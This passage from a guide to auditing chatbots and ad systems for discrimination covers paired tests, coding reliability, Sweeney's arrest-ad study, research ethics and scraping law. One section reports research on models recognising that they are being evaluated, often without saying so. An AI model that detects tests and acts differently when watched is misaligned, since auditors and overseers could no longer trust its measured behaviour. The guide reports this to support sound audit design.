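Noise explains part of the difference between the two routes, whose websites overlapped by only 12%, since even two identical requests to ChatGPT's interface shared only 26% of their websites. It doesn't explain all of the difference, because repeated requests through the same route still overlapped more than requests through different routes.

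If an audit makes a claim about what the public sees, it should use the public interface. If the decisions come from software that other companies have built on the API, such as many hiring tools, it should use the API. But querying an interface is slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and at that rate the 800 queries in the invented audit would take about 16 hours. An auditor who doesn't have time to run a larger query set this way can use the API for most of it and send a random sample through the interface as a check.

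### Checking for answers meant only for auditors

A company could also change what its API returns to auditors. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra write in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (2025) that researchers who use an API must either trust that its data match what users see or find a way to check.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023; originally titled *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*) explains why it is risky to trust the answers from a company's audit API. If a regulator requires a company to provide an API for audits, the company could connect it to a fairer model than the one it uses for the public, which the researchers call fairwashing. An auditor with no other source sees only the API's answers, and a company that knows the questions and the fairness test can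 produce a consistent set of answers that passes. Sending more queries doesn't help, because they all go to the same substitute model.

The proposed solution is to compare the API's answers with answers scraped from the public interface. A few mismatches don't prove that the company is dishonest, since the two sources may not agree perfectly even if it is honest. If they normally agree with probability *q*, then *N* checks should produce about *N*(1 − *q*) mismatches, and the auditor looks for a count well above that.

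The researchers simulated this with census data and a model that predicted high incomes for women about a quarter as often as for men. On the audit API, they changed enough of the women's results to make the model appear to comply. The auditor had to guess each person's gender from their first name and was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor used 127 of the 750 queries for these checks, in which wrong guesses alone would cause about seven mismatches. With this many checks, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

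The method works only if the company also can't recognise the auditor on the public interface. The auditor must estimate *q* from independent sources, because a company that supplied the figure could make its manipulation look like ordinary error. Both conditions are hard to meet with chatbots. A chatbot's API and public interface differ for many reasons other than manipulation, and nobody outside the company knows how large a difference those reasons would produce. A mismatch is therefore good evidence that API results don't describe the public product, but weak evidence of manipulation. For example, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections, but a faulty API could have caused them as easily as deliberate manipulation. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), designing audits that withstand advanced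 manipulation is still an open problem.

### Turning answers into data

The auditor should save each response in full. Uberti-Bona Marin's team kept the page as the user would have seen it, a screenshot and the data sent to the browser. These records let them compare the links in the text of AI Overviews with a separate panel of sources, which listed about one more website on average.

Coding means sorting the saved answers into categories. A simple rule can recognise a plain yes or no. Refusals and failed requests need their own categories. If a chatbot refuses more often when the applicant is a woman, deleting the refusals would hide that difference in treatment.

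Longer answers require judgement, so two people should code a sample independently, using written definitions. They will sometimes agree by luck, and chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa allow for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When most answers fall in one category, coders will often agree by chance. If two coders each put 90% of answers in one category at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. If they actually agreed on 90% of answers, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.44. Similarly, when three members of Uberti-Bona Marin's team decided which user questions asked for shopping advice, all three agreed on 89.3% of the questions, but a chance-corrected measure gave 0.65 because nearly all the questions belonged in the same category.

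Researchers increasingly use language models to code responses. When Kirgis and colleagues had two people and GPT-5 grade the same conversations, the two people's scores correlated at only 0.41, and each person agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. GPT-5 could still be wrong, because a coder that makes fewer random errors can agree more closely with each person while sharing their biases. The main findings stayed the same whichever grader the researchers used.

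In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much coding by language models can distort conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small ones for half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. By choosing among the models and a few wordings of the instructions, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the false hypotheses. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but in this study accuracy explained only a small part of the risk of a wrong conclusion.

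Some coding errors only weaken a finding. If a coder recognises 95% of the yes answers and 95% of the no answers in both versions, the measured gap will be 90% of the real one, so a gap of 7 points will be measured as 6.3. Errors that affect one version more than the other are worse, because they can create a gap. Suppose the chatbot approves 60% of both men and women, but the coder misses 5% of the yes answers about women. The women's rate appears to be 57%, and the auditor reports a gap of 3 points that doesn't exist. To guard against this, she should hide the names from the coder, whether it is a person or a model, and measure accuracy separately for each version.

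Measuring accuracy requires answers that people have coded by hand. The Slovak research institute KInIT did this for an audit of TikTok, described in its *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026). On 350 hand-labelled videos, the best model identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time, and the video's stance on it 90% to 100% of the time. But the researchers tested stance on only 50 videos per topic, and a score of 90% on 50 videos is compatible with a true accuracy from about 79% to 96%. They also used these videos to choose the model, which tends to make the chosen model look slightly better than it is. Testing it again on a fresh sample is safer.

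Auditors can also run the model several times on the same answers. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), four models coded every item 90 times, in sets of 5 to 30 runs. Repeated runs show whether a model codes consistently, but a consistent model may make the same mistake every time.

For a small audit, human coding alone may be best. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels led to false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. But 100 labels are often too few to detect a real effect. Statistically correcting the mixed labels also reduces false positives, but more real effects then go undetected.

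### Analysing the 400 pairs

In the invented audit, the chatbot answered yes to 248 applications in version A and 220 in version B. Sorting the pairs by both answers gives

| | Version B: yes | Version B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: yes | 188 | 60 | 248 |
| Version A: no | 32 | 120 | 152 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

The rates are 62% and 55%, so the treatment gap is 7 percentage points:

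(60 − 32) / 400 = 0.07

The answers differed in 92 pairs, or 23% of the total. That doesn't show that the name matters, because two identical queries can also get different answers. But random variation should favour the man's version about as often as the woman's. If the name has no effect, each of the 92 pairs is like a coin toss. On average, 46 would favour the man, with a standard deviation of √92 / 2, or 4.8. The real count of 60 is 14 higher, which is 2.9 standard deviations. Squaring that number gives the McNemar statistic, which has a simpler formula:

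(60 − 32)² / (60 + 32) = 784 / 92 ≈ 8.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the name had no effect, a value of 8.5 or more would occur about 0.35% of the time.

The auditor should also report how large or small the true gap could plausibly be. Each pair scores 1 if only version A got a yes, −1 if only version B did, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 92/400 − 0.07², or 0.225, so the standard error of the gap is

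√(0.225 / 400) ≈ 0.024

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 7 points, from about 2.4 to 11.6 points. The chatbot probably favours the men's versions, but the interval is too wide to show whether the effect is small or substantial.

If she had treated the answers as two separate groups of 400 rather than as pairs, the interval would have run from about 0.2 to 13.8 points. Pairing makes the result more precise because the strength of an application affects both versions and cancels out.

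The ratio of the two rates is 0.55/0.62, or 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The same result looks worse when counted as rejections, because the chatbot turned down the women's versions 18% more often than the men's (45% against 38%).

### Answers that are not independent

The calculation so far assumes that each pair provides separate evidence. Suppose the auditor wrote only 20 basic résumés and adapted each of them to 20 jobs. If one résumé contains a phrase that makes the chatbot react strongly to a woman's name, all 20 of its pairs will show the effect. Clustering of this kind increases the variance of the gap by a factor of

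1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of pairs per résumé and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two pairs from the same résumé. With *m* = 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and the interval widens to between 0.5 and 13.5 points. With a correlation of 0.1, it runs from −0.9 to 14.9, and the auditor can no longer rule out that there is no gap.

She can allow for clustering by calculating one average gap for each résumé and analysing the 20 averages. She can also use the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws random samples from the data, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. The computer has to draw whole résumés, each with all its pairs. Damião and colleagues' intervals are probably too narrow, because they drew individual mentions of parties, and mentions in the same answer are likely to be related. Wang, Baumann and colleagues drew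 whole questions, keeping the repeat runs of each question together.

### Testing many gaps at once

The main result would also be less convincing if it were one of many comparisons. Suppose the auditor tested 20 occupations separately and found a probability of 0.0035 in one of them. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests the threshold is 0.0025, so this result would fail, although it would have passed with ten tests.

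Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared API and interface accuracy in 63 combinations of system and test, and used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method. It aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the reported findings. The researcher ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

probability ≤ (rank / number of tests) × 0.05

The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the probabilities from a set of tests from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. The largest probability that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. If the three smallest probabilities in 20 tests are 0.001, 0.0035 and 0.006, their thresholds at the 5% level are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so all three pass. The Bonferroni correction applies the 0.0025 threshold to every test, so only the first would pass.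 Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for problems that deserve a closer look, while Bonferroni is better if a single false accusation would do serious harm. Neither works if the auditor leaves out the tests that found nothing.

### How many pairs to send

To choose a sample size, the auditor needs the smallest gap she cares about, *D*, and an estimate of the share of pairs that will get different answers, *d*, which she can take from a small pilot. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, the number of pairs is roughly

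*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d* / *D*²

With *d* = 0.23 and *D* = 0.07, she needs about 370 pairs, so 400 was a reasonable choice. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many, or about 1,470. Clustering multiplies the number of pairs needed by the same factor as it multiplies the variance. With 20 pairs per résumé and a correlation of 0.05, detecting the 7-point gap would take about 720 pairs.

New applications are usually a better use of the budget than repeat runs. Sending 40 pairs ten times costs as much as sending 400 pairs once, but it covers only 40 applications and reduces only the error from the chatbot's random variation. The auditor can measure that variation by repeating a random subset of perhaps 50 pairs, and spend the rest of her budget on new applications.

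## What a measured discrepancy can establish

The invented hiring audit found a gap of 7 percentage points in favour of men, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Saying that the chatbot discriminates against women goes further, and depends on five premises:

1. The two versions of each query differ only in the attribute under study.
2. The outputs differ by more than chance would produce.
3. The queries resemble the ones people really send.
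4. The system treats the auditor's queries like anyone else's.
5. The difference harms someone.

An auditor who concludes that a system misinforms people needs a correct standard instead of the first premise, but the other four premises still apply. When a premise fails, the auditor can usually still make a narrower claim. For example, if the queries are unlike anything people send, the auditor can still say how the system answered those queries.

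### Sweeney's arrest advertisements

Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), is a good case for testing these premises because its result is clear but people still disagree about the cause. Sweeney started with 63 first names that were much more common among either Black or white babies, most taken from earlier research such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's. She collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. In autumn 2012 she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the Reuters website, where Google also placed the advertisements.

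Most of the advertisements offered to sell public records about the person. Of the four companies that advertised most, only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest". Some of its advertisements simply offered a background report, while others gave the person's name followed by "Arrested?".

| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched on each site | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate advertisements on Reuters | 488 | 638 |
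| Share of those suggesting an arrest | 60% | 48% |
| Instant Checkmate advertisements on Google | 366 | 66 |
| Share of those suggesting an arrest | 92% | 80% |

The well-known figure of 25% comes from dividing 60% by 48% and describes only the advertisements that Instant Checkmate placed on Reuters. Across all searches, Reuters showed about 35 arrest advertisements per 100 Black names and 23 per 100 white names, or 53% more for Black names. On Google, the company's advertisements seldom appeared for white names, so comparing their wording misses most of the gap.

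People's arrest records probably don't explain the discrepancy, because the advertisements appeared whether or not Instant Checkmate's database held an arrest under the name searched. The company had an arrest record for a Kristen Sparrow, but a search for her name brought up only its competitors' advertisements.

### What a name conveys besides race

The first names conveyed race. In the photographs Sweeney found, 88% of the people with Black names appeared to be Black and 96% of those with white names appeared to be white. But a first name also indicates a person's sex and may suggest class. In her Reuters counts, 68% of the company's advertisements for Black men's names suggested an arrest, compared with 49% for white men's names. For women the figures were 53% and 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence of a racial difference on Reuters therefore comes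 from men's names.

Black first names are also rarer, and because Sweeney used the names of real people, the last names in her two groups differed too. An auditor can choose first names of similar frequency and combine each with the same last names. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) took the second precaution in their follow-up to Sweeney's study, *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, which combined 62 first names with 14 last names. If a system responds to a name's rarity rather than to race, people with Black names are still worse off, but the discrepancy is then evidence of unequal outcomes rather than of a response to race itself.

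In their textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise a more basic objection by asking what it would mean for two people to be identical except for race. They describe a study in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 American dealerships, and dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. The researchers matched the testers' age, education and clothes and gave them a script, but did not try to remove differences in accent. Accent is arguably part of what people understand by race, so removing those differences would have tested something narrower. The best reply is that strict matching gives a minimum estimate of the effect of race, because if changing only a name alters the result, changing everything that goes with race would probably alter it more.

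### Whether the gap could be chance

The 11-point gap on Reuters is nearly four times what chance would typically produce if every advertisement counts as separate evidence. But advertisements for the same first name tend to be alike. Dustin, a white name, got arrest advertisements 38 times out of 47, and Imani, a Black name, only twice out of eight. A stricter test weights each first name equally. The average share of arrest advertisements is then 59% for the 31 Black names and 47% for the 31 white ones. This gap is still about three times its standard error of about 4 points, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual names.

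### Whether the queries resemble real use

A company can object that an auditor used its product in a way that customers don't. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon complained that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80%, although the company recommended 99% for public safety. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting and therefore probably the one users relied on.

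Vecchione and colleagues argue that audits are most useful when they test systems under actual rather than ideal conditions. They point out that police departments have put sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes into face-recognition systems, which is not a recommended use. Testing under actual conditions requires some knowledge of how people use the product. Auditors who lack that knowledge can report results under both the default and the recommended settings.

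Sweeney's searches were realistic in that she looked up real people on working websites, as employers do. Lambrecht and Tucker cite a survey in which about 69% of employers said they used search engines to research candidates.

### When a system can recognise a test

Audits of employers work because an employer has no reason to suspect an invented résumé. Auditors of language models can't rely on this as much. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

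Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. But recognition does not always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

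Ordinary-looking queries are probably less exposed to this problem than staged scenarios. In earlier work cited by Li and colleagues, models were best at identifying tests of agents, which involve many steps and so give a model more information to go on. By contrast, a question copied from a real user and sent through the public interface is indistinguishable from the original. Many audit queries are less natural. Templates and very tidy résumés can look artificial, and short questions made up much of the test material in Li's study.

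An auditor can check whether a model can tell the audit's queries from real users' queries by mixing the two and asking the model to sort them. She should word the request in several ways, because Li's team found that a wording that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, a paired audit is more likely to miss a real gap than to produce a false one. Both versions of a résumé look equally like a test, and a model that recognised a test of discrimination would probably treat them alike. The possibility of recognition is therefore a much stronger objection to an audit that finds no gap than to one that finds a gap.

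### From output to harm

Systems can give different outputs to different people without harming anyone. Few people mind, for example, if men and women see different clothing advertisements. An advertisement suggesting that a job applicant has been arrested is more serious, because an employer may see it and the applicant may lose the job without knowing that the advertisement exists.

Sweeney used the four-fifths rule from American employment law as a benchmark, though she did not measure whether anyone lost a job. On Reuters, 40% of the company's advertisements for Black names were neutral, compared with 52% for white names, a ratio of 0.77, which is just below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The comparison indicates how large the gap is, but not whether it was illegal, because the rule does not govern advertisements.

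When a chatbot gives wrong answers, the number of people it misleads depends on more than its error rate:

people misled = people who ask × share of answers that are wrong × share who read the error × share who believe it

A scraping audit estimates only the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a million people ask a question and 20% get a wrong answer. If half of those people read the mistaken part and 30% of those readers believe it, the chatbot has misled 30,000 people rather than 200,000.

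Sweeney's audit counted every name once, but people search for some names far more often than others. In Lambrecht and Tucker's data, the average white name had about 13,000 searches a month and the average Black name about 4,600. White names could therefore appear with more arrest advertisements in total, even though each search for a Black name was more likely to produce one. The total is more informative about what searchers see, and the rate per search about the risk to the person named.

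Measuring belief requires an experiment on people, like the one in which Kay and colleagues changed the mix of women and men in image results. Companies can also study users' reactions in ways that outsiders can't. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an internal audit of Bing in which researchers treated rewording a search as a sign of dissatisfaction with the results. They found no difference in satisfaction between women and men, but mild differences by age.

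### Three explanations for Sweeney's result

Sweeney's audit establishes that searches for Black names brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest, but not why. Instant Checkmate may have targeted Black names with those advertisements. In statements preserved by the AI Incident Database (2013), the company denied ever engaging in racial profiling, and Google said that it did none and that advertisers chose their own keywords. Instant Checkmate also told Sweeney that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names.

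Both companies could be telling the truth. An advertiser can supply several ad texts for the same search, and Google's system learns which one gets the most clicks and shows it more often. If people searching for Black names were more likely to click on "Arrested?", the system would gradually show them that text more often, even if nobody at either company intended it.

A third possibility is that the system learns more slowly about rare names. Google stops showing an advertisement it judges to be low quality, a judgement based partly on how often people click on it. Google must show the advertisement repeatedly before it can judge its quality, and this takes longer when few people search for the name.

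Lambrecht and Tucker tested this in 2019 by buying advertisements themselves. They set up 865 campaigns, one for each full name, all with the same advertisement for government jobs. People clicked at similar rates, 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names. But after six weeks, Google still considered the advertisement eligible to appear in 22% of the Black-name campaigns and only 11% of the white-name ones. It had assigned a quality score to 95% of the white-name campaigns but only 74% of the Black-name ones. Among names with about 550 searches a month, the gap in eligibility was 3 points instead of 11 and was not distinguishable from chance.

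Their experiment shows that slow learning can produce a racial gap without anyone intending it, but not that slow learning produced the gap Sweeney found. The campaigns had only one text, so the system never had to choose between a neutral advertisement and one about arrest. The name people had searched for also gave them little reason to react differently to a government job, but it might well affect how they react to the word "arrest". Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge that advertisers' deliberate policies may also have contributed to Sweeney's result.

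### Tests that could separate them

If only one of the three explanations were true, each would leave a different trace.

| Explanation | When the advertisements first run | As searches accumulate | Among names searched equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertiser targets Black names | Gap | Gap remains | Gap |
| Users click differently | No gap | Gap grows | Gap |
| The system learns slowly about rare names | No gap | Gap opens, then closes | No gap |

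Slow learning would explain the gap only if people also clicked less on the arrest text than on the neutral one, so that the system dropped it sooner for common names. Click records for each text would help test this, but only Google and the advertiser have them. Sweeney searched each name once per site, so her main results can't show how the gap changed over time. An outside auditor could repeat the searches for months, but heavy repetition might affect the result, because each search without a click may count against the advertisement. Fifty extra searches would affect the result more for a rare name than for a common one.

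Pairing the same last names with different first names would test the company's account. If the company assigned texts only by last name, and Google's system did nothing further, the gap between first names should disappear.

The explanations also call for different remedies. A regulator could order an advertiser to stop targeting names, but that would not change which ads users click. If the cause is slow learning, Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms pool data across groups. Sweeney proposed that Google measure the imbalance as it arises and lower the ranking of the advertisements responsible, a remedy that doesn't depend on the cause.

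### Effect on the output and cause inside the system

Randomised queries can show that a name changed the output, but not how the system produced that change, because a written rule and a pattern learned from clicks can produce the same outputs. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) cites a distinction between functionality audits, which examine how an algorithm works, and impact audits, which examine its outputs. Scraping audits are usually impact audits.

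Even a very careful experiment can leave the source of a discrepancy unclear. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), by Amit Datta and colleagues, audited Google's advertising settings and found that simulated men saw more advertisements promising high pay than simulated women did. The researchers trained a program on part of the data to tell the groups apart by the advertisements they received, then tested it on the rest. Barocas and his co-authors conclude that the gender setting affected the advertisements, but that the study could not distinguish targeting by the advertiser from effects of Google's own system.

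A plausible guess about the cause of a discrepancy can also be wrong. Journalists found that the office-supply shop Staples offered online discounts in areas that were wealthier on average. Whether a competitor had a shop within about 20 miles explained most of the variation, although income would have been a natural guess. Location did affect price, and poorer areas were at a disadvantage, but a ban on using income data would have changed nothing.

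Auditors can learn more about causes by becoming customers of the system. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements aimed at a broad audience, so that any skew had to arise after the advertiser's targeting. Both the budget and the content of an advertisement affected who saw it. So did transparent images, which people couldn't see but Facebook's software could still analyse. Users couldn't have reacted to these images, so the platform's own analysis of them must have played a part.

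In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) used the same kind of access to explain why fewer women than men saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology. They found that showing advertisements to younger women costs more, so a system designed to keep costs down shows more advertisements to men.

### When an audit finds no gap

An audit that finds no gap provides weaker evidence than one that finds a large gap, partly because small samples can miss real effects. If the 92 pairs with different answers in the hiring audit had split evenly, the measured gap would be zero, but the 95% interval would still run from about −4.7 to 4.7 points. Rare faults are even easier to miss. If an auditor finds no errors in *n* independent queries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so a clean result on 300 queries is compatible with one error in every hundred answers.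 At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million such questions a day would make 10,000 errors daily.

An audit can also be large enough but test the wrong explanation. To find out whether Google reinforces people's political views, Ronald Robertson and colleagues collected results on political topics from participants' own computers, in both normal and private browser windows. They found that the personalised results were no more partisan than those from private windows. Francesca Tripodi's interviews and observations suggest that the reinforcement happens earlier, when people choose what to type. Someone who has heard that protests by players drove away American football viewers might search for "NFL ratings down", while someone who has heard the opposite might search for "NFL ratings up", and each finds pages that agree with what they had heard. An audit that gives everyone the same query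 can't detect this, however many people take part.

Sometimes a system passes because the test sets a low standard. Image results that match American employment figures, for example, may still show far more men than women, and may not match the figures in other countries. Barocas and his co-authors therefore warn against treating a passed test as proof that a system is fair. They also note that researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the published record probably makes discrepancies look more common than they are.

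A null result is more useful when the auditor reports the largest gap consistent with the data. An employer learns much more from "no gap larger than 2 points on these queries" than from "no evidence of bias". The auditor can also include a difference that should affect the system's output, as Armstrong and colleagues did when they checked that GPT-3.5 scored a teacher's résumé lower for a software job. If the audit doesn't detect even that difference, its failure to find a gap between men and women is very weak evidence that none exists.

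## Consent, deception and legal limits

Researchers normally need people's informed consent before studying them, but an audit of employers works only if the employers don't know about it. An employer who receives an invented résumé therefore spends time on an applicant who doesn't exist, without having agreed to.

### Why researchers may deceive employers

Sandvig and colleagues raise the objection that audit studies waste people's time, including that of people who have done nothing wrong, and often aim to show that participants are immoral or even criminal. Many published studies don't mention telling participants afterwards that they were studied. Urman and colleagues point out that telling them can cause further harm, because a recruiter may be upset to learn that she rejected a minority candidate, or may face legal trouble.

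The usual defence comes from the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics by an American government commission. It asks researchers to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. They may withhold information from participants only if the study would not work otherwise, the hidden risks are minimal, and there is a plan to inform participants afterwards when appropriate. Correspondence studies meet the first two conditions fairly easily. There is often no other reliable way to document discrimination, an extra résumé takes an employer little time to read, and academics publish averages rather than the names of employers. The studies are weaker on the third condition, although "when appropriate" allows some exceptions.

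A case from 2001 shows the limits of the defence. To study customer service, a professor at Columbia University's business school wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. Some owners suspected that the letters were false and complained. The dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued the professor and the university for libel and emotional distress. The study may not strictly have been an audit, since press reports mention no random assignment, but it used the same kind of deception. The defence is weaker here because an accusation of poisoning burdens a business much more than an extra résumé does, and knowing how restaurants handle complaints is much less valuable than evidence of illegal discrimination.

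### When the subject is a machine

Most of these objections concern people, so they are much weaker when a script queries software. In a 2021 talk that Urman and colleagues discuss, Sandvig argued that algorithm audits are easier to justify than audits of landlords. A large platform would hardly notice the queries, and a fault in its algorithm can affect far more people. Companies tend to see their servers as private property, and Sandvig recalled one that compared scraping to walking into a shop and digging a hole in the floor "for scientific purposes".

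An audit adds very little load to a large platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people in the European Union who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. Even if each sent only one query a month, an audit of 1.5 million queries, about as many as Keita and colleagues needed for their hiring audit, would add less than 1% to the month's total. Researchers who use an API also pay for the computing. The same script could slow down a small charity's website for everyone, so auditors should adjust their query rate to the size of the service.

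False data is a greater concern if the system learns from its users. Repeated searches can change which advertisements a search engine shows, and a company may train its next chatbot on users' conversations. A few thousand invented conversations are unlikely to matter among many millions, but auditors can opt out of training where the company allows it.

Urman and colleagues object mainly that Sandvig's argument considers researchers and companies but leaves out users. Some online studies leave lasting traces, such as fake posts or faulty code submitted to a software project. One more advertisement among the many a person sees each day does little harm, but posting offensive messages in a self-help forum to test whether moderators remove them could hurt vulnerable people. Clumsy studies can also spoil a platform for later researchers, because users learn to recognise such studies and change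 their behaviour.

A scraping audit avoids most of this because usually only the auditor sees the answers. But some systems pass their output to other people. If a hiring tool forwards promising applicants to a recruiter, or a chatbot can send emails, an audit may again take up the time of someone who never consented. Auditors should then use a test version or stop the process before it reaches anyone.

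An audit can threaten privacy even when it affects nobody's experience. Sweeney's searches returned advertisements about more than 2,000 real people, and some of the advertisements suggested that the person had been arrested. Publishing them all could have repeated the harm she was studying. An auditor who submits real job applications to a chatbot also gives the applicants' details to the company that runs it. Removing names and contact details first, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their résumés, reduces the privacy risk.

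### Computer-crime law in the United States

In 2014 one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If a website's owner can define authorisation in its terms of service, breaking those terms could be a crime. Sandvig and his colleagues cited the case of Andrew Auernheimer, who was sentenced to three and a half years in prison for sending requests to a public AT&T website. An appeals court overturned the conviction in April 2014, but only because the trial was held in the wrong state.

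Christian Sandvig and several other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court in 2016 because they wanted to test employment sites for discrimination using fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that this would not be a crime under the Act. It then dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Sandvig considers it too narrow.

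In *Van Buren v. United States* (June 2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police officer who had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the Act covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not using permitted access for a bad purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract can close the gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

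Later decisions also reduced the risk of prosecution. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act. That same year, the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, against the sites' terms, was not enough to justify charges. The department can withdraw this policy, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

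An auditor who queries a chatbot through an ordinary account faces a fairly low risk of criminal prosecution. The risk grows if she gets around a technical block or returns under another name after the company has banned her. Sandvig and his colleagues recommended paying people to run searches partly because they feared prosecution for using scripts, and that reason is now much weaker.

### What terms of service can still do

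Breaking a website's terms can still be a breach of contract. The company that scraped LinkedIn won its argument about computer crime but lost on the contract, and in 2022 it agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it. Whether a contract applies can depend on its wording and on whether the scraper has an account. In 2024 a federal court found that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit scraping public pages without logging in.

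Terms of service also affect audits well before any lawsuit. Sandvig and his colleagues reported that some scholarly associations required researchers to obey them, which could make an audit impossible to publish. According to Urman and colleagues, university lawyers typically advise against collecting the data, and ethics boards say the matter is outside their remit. Researchers often go ahead without formal approval and have little protection if the company objects. Tenured professors can usually count on the university's lawyers, but researchers on short contracts, or whose visas depend on their jobs, have more to lose and may choose safer topics.

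Companies sometimes ban scraping that they don't mind. Urman and colleagues describe a platform whose representative was interested in their findings and had no objection to research, but said the ban had to stay because competitors might otherwise take large amounts of data. Another company gave one of these researchers permission to collect data but, on its lawyers' advice, declined to confirm it in a form that a journal could see. A broad ban takes a company almost no effort, whereas a carefully written exception takes work and carries some legal risk.

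### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The best-known case of retaliation, Facebook's against New York University's Ad Observatory, involved no prosecution or lawsuit. The researchers wanted to know how political advertisers targeted people on Facebook, but Facebook's public archive of political advertisements left out much of the targeting information. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. The volunteers used their own accounts, so this was a noninvasive user audit, although Facebook called it scraping.

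Facebook ordered the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, and they refused. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which cut off their access to the advertising archive and to a tool for tracking popular posts, which they were using to study misinformation.

Facebook said it disabled the accounts to protect privacy, because the extension collected information about people who had not consented. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose ads were meant to be seen. Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency. Two days after Facebook disabled the accounts, a senior official at the agency wrote to the company that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

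Facebook had some reason to be cautious. An academic's personality quiz had earlier collected data on tens of millions of its users, including friends of the people who installed it, and the data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. People who say they are collecting data for research may misuse it, and the company may be blamed. But the extension collected advertisements, not data about users' friends, and Facebook could have asked for an independent inspection of its published code, so closing the accounts was hard to justify on privacy grounds. Urman and colleagues list this case with that of AlgorithmWatch, which ended a study of Instagram after legal threats from Facebook.

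### The terms of AI companies

AI companies distinguish between their public chatbots and their APIs. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use prohibited users from extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms prohibited access by bot or script without an API key or the company's permission. Google's 2024 general terms were narrower, and prohibited automated access that violated the machine-readable instructions on its web pages.

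APIs are meant for automated queries, so an auditor can usually send a large query set through one within the rate limits. OpenAI's publication policy welcomed research into weaknesses and bias in the models available through its API. But API results don't always match what the public sees, and an auditor who obeys terms like OpenAI's can study the public chatbot only by typing the questions herself or asking other people to type them.

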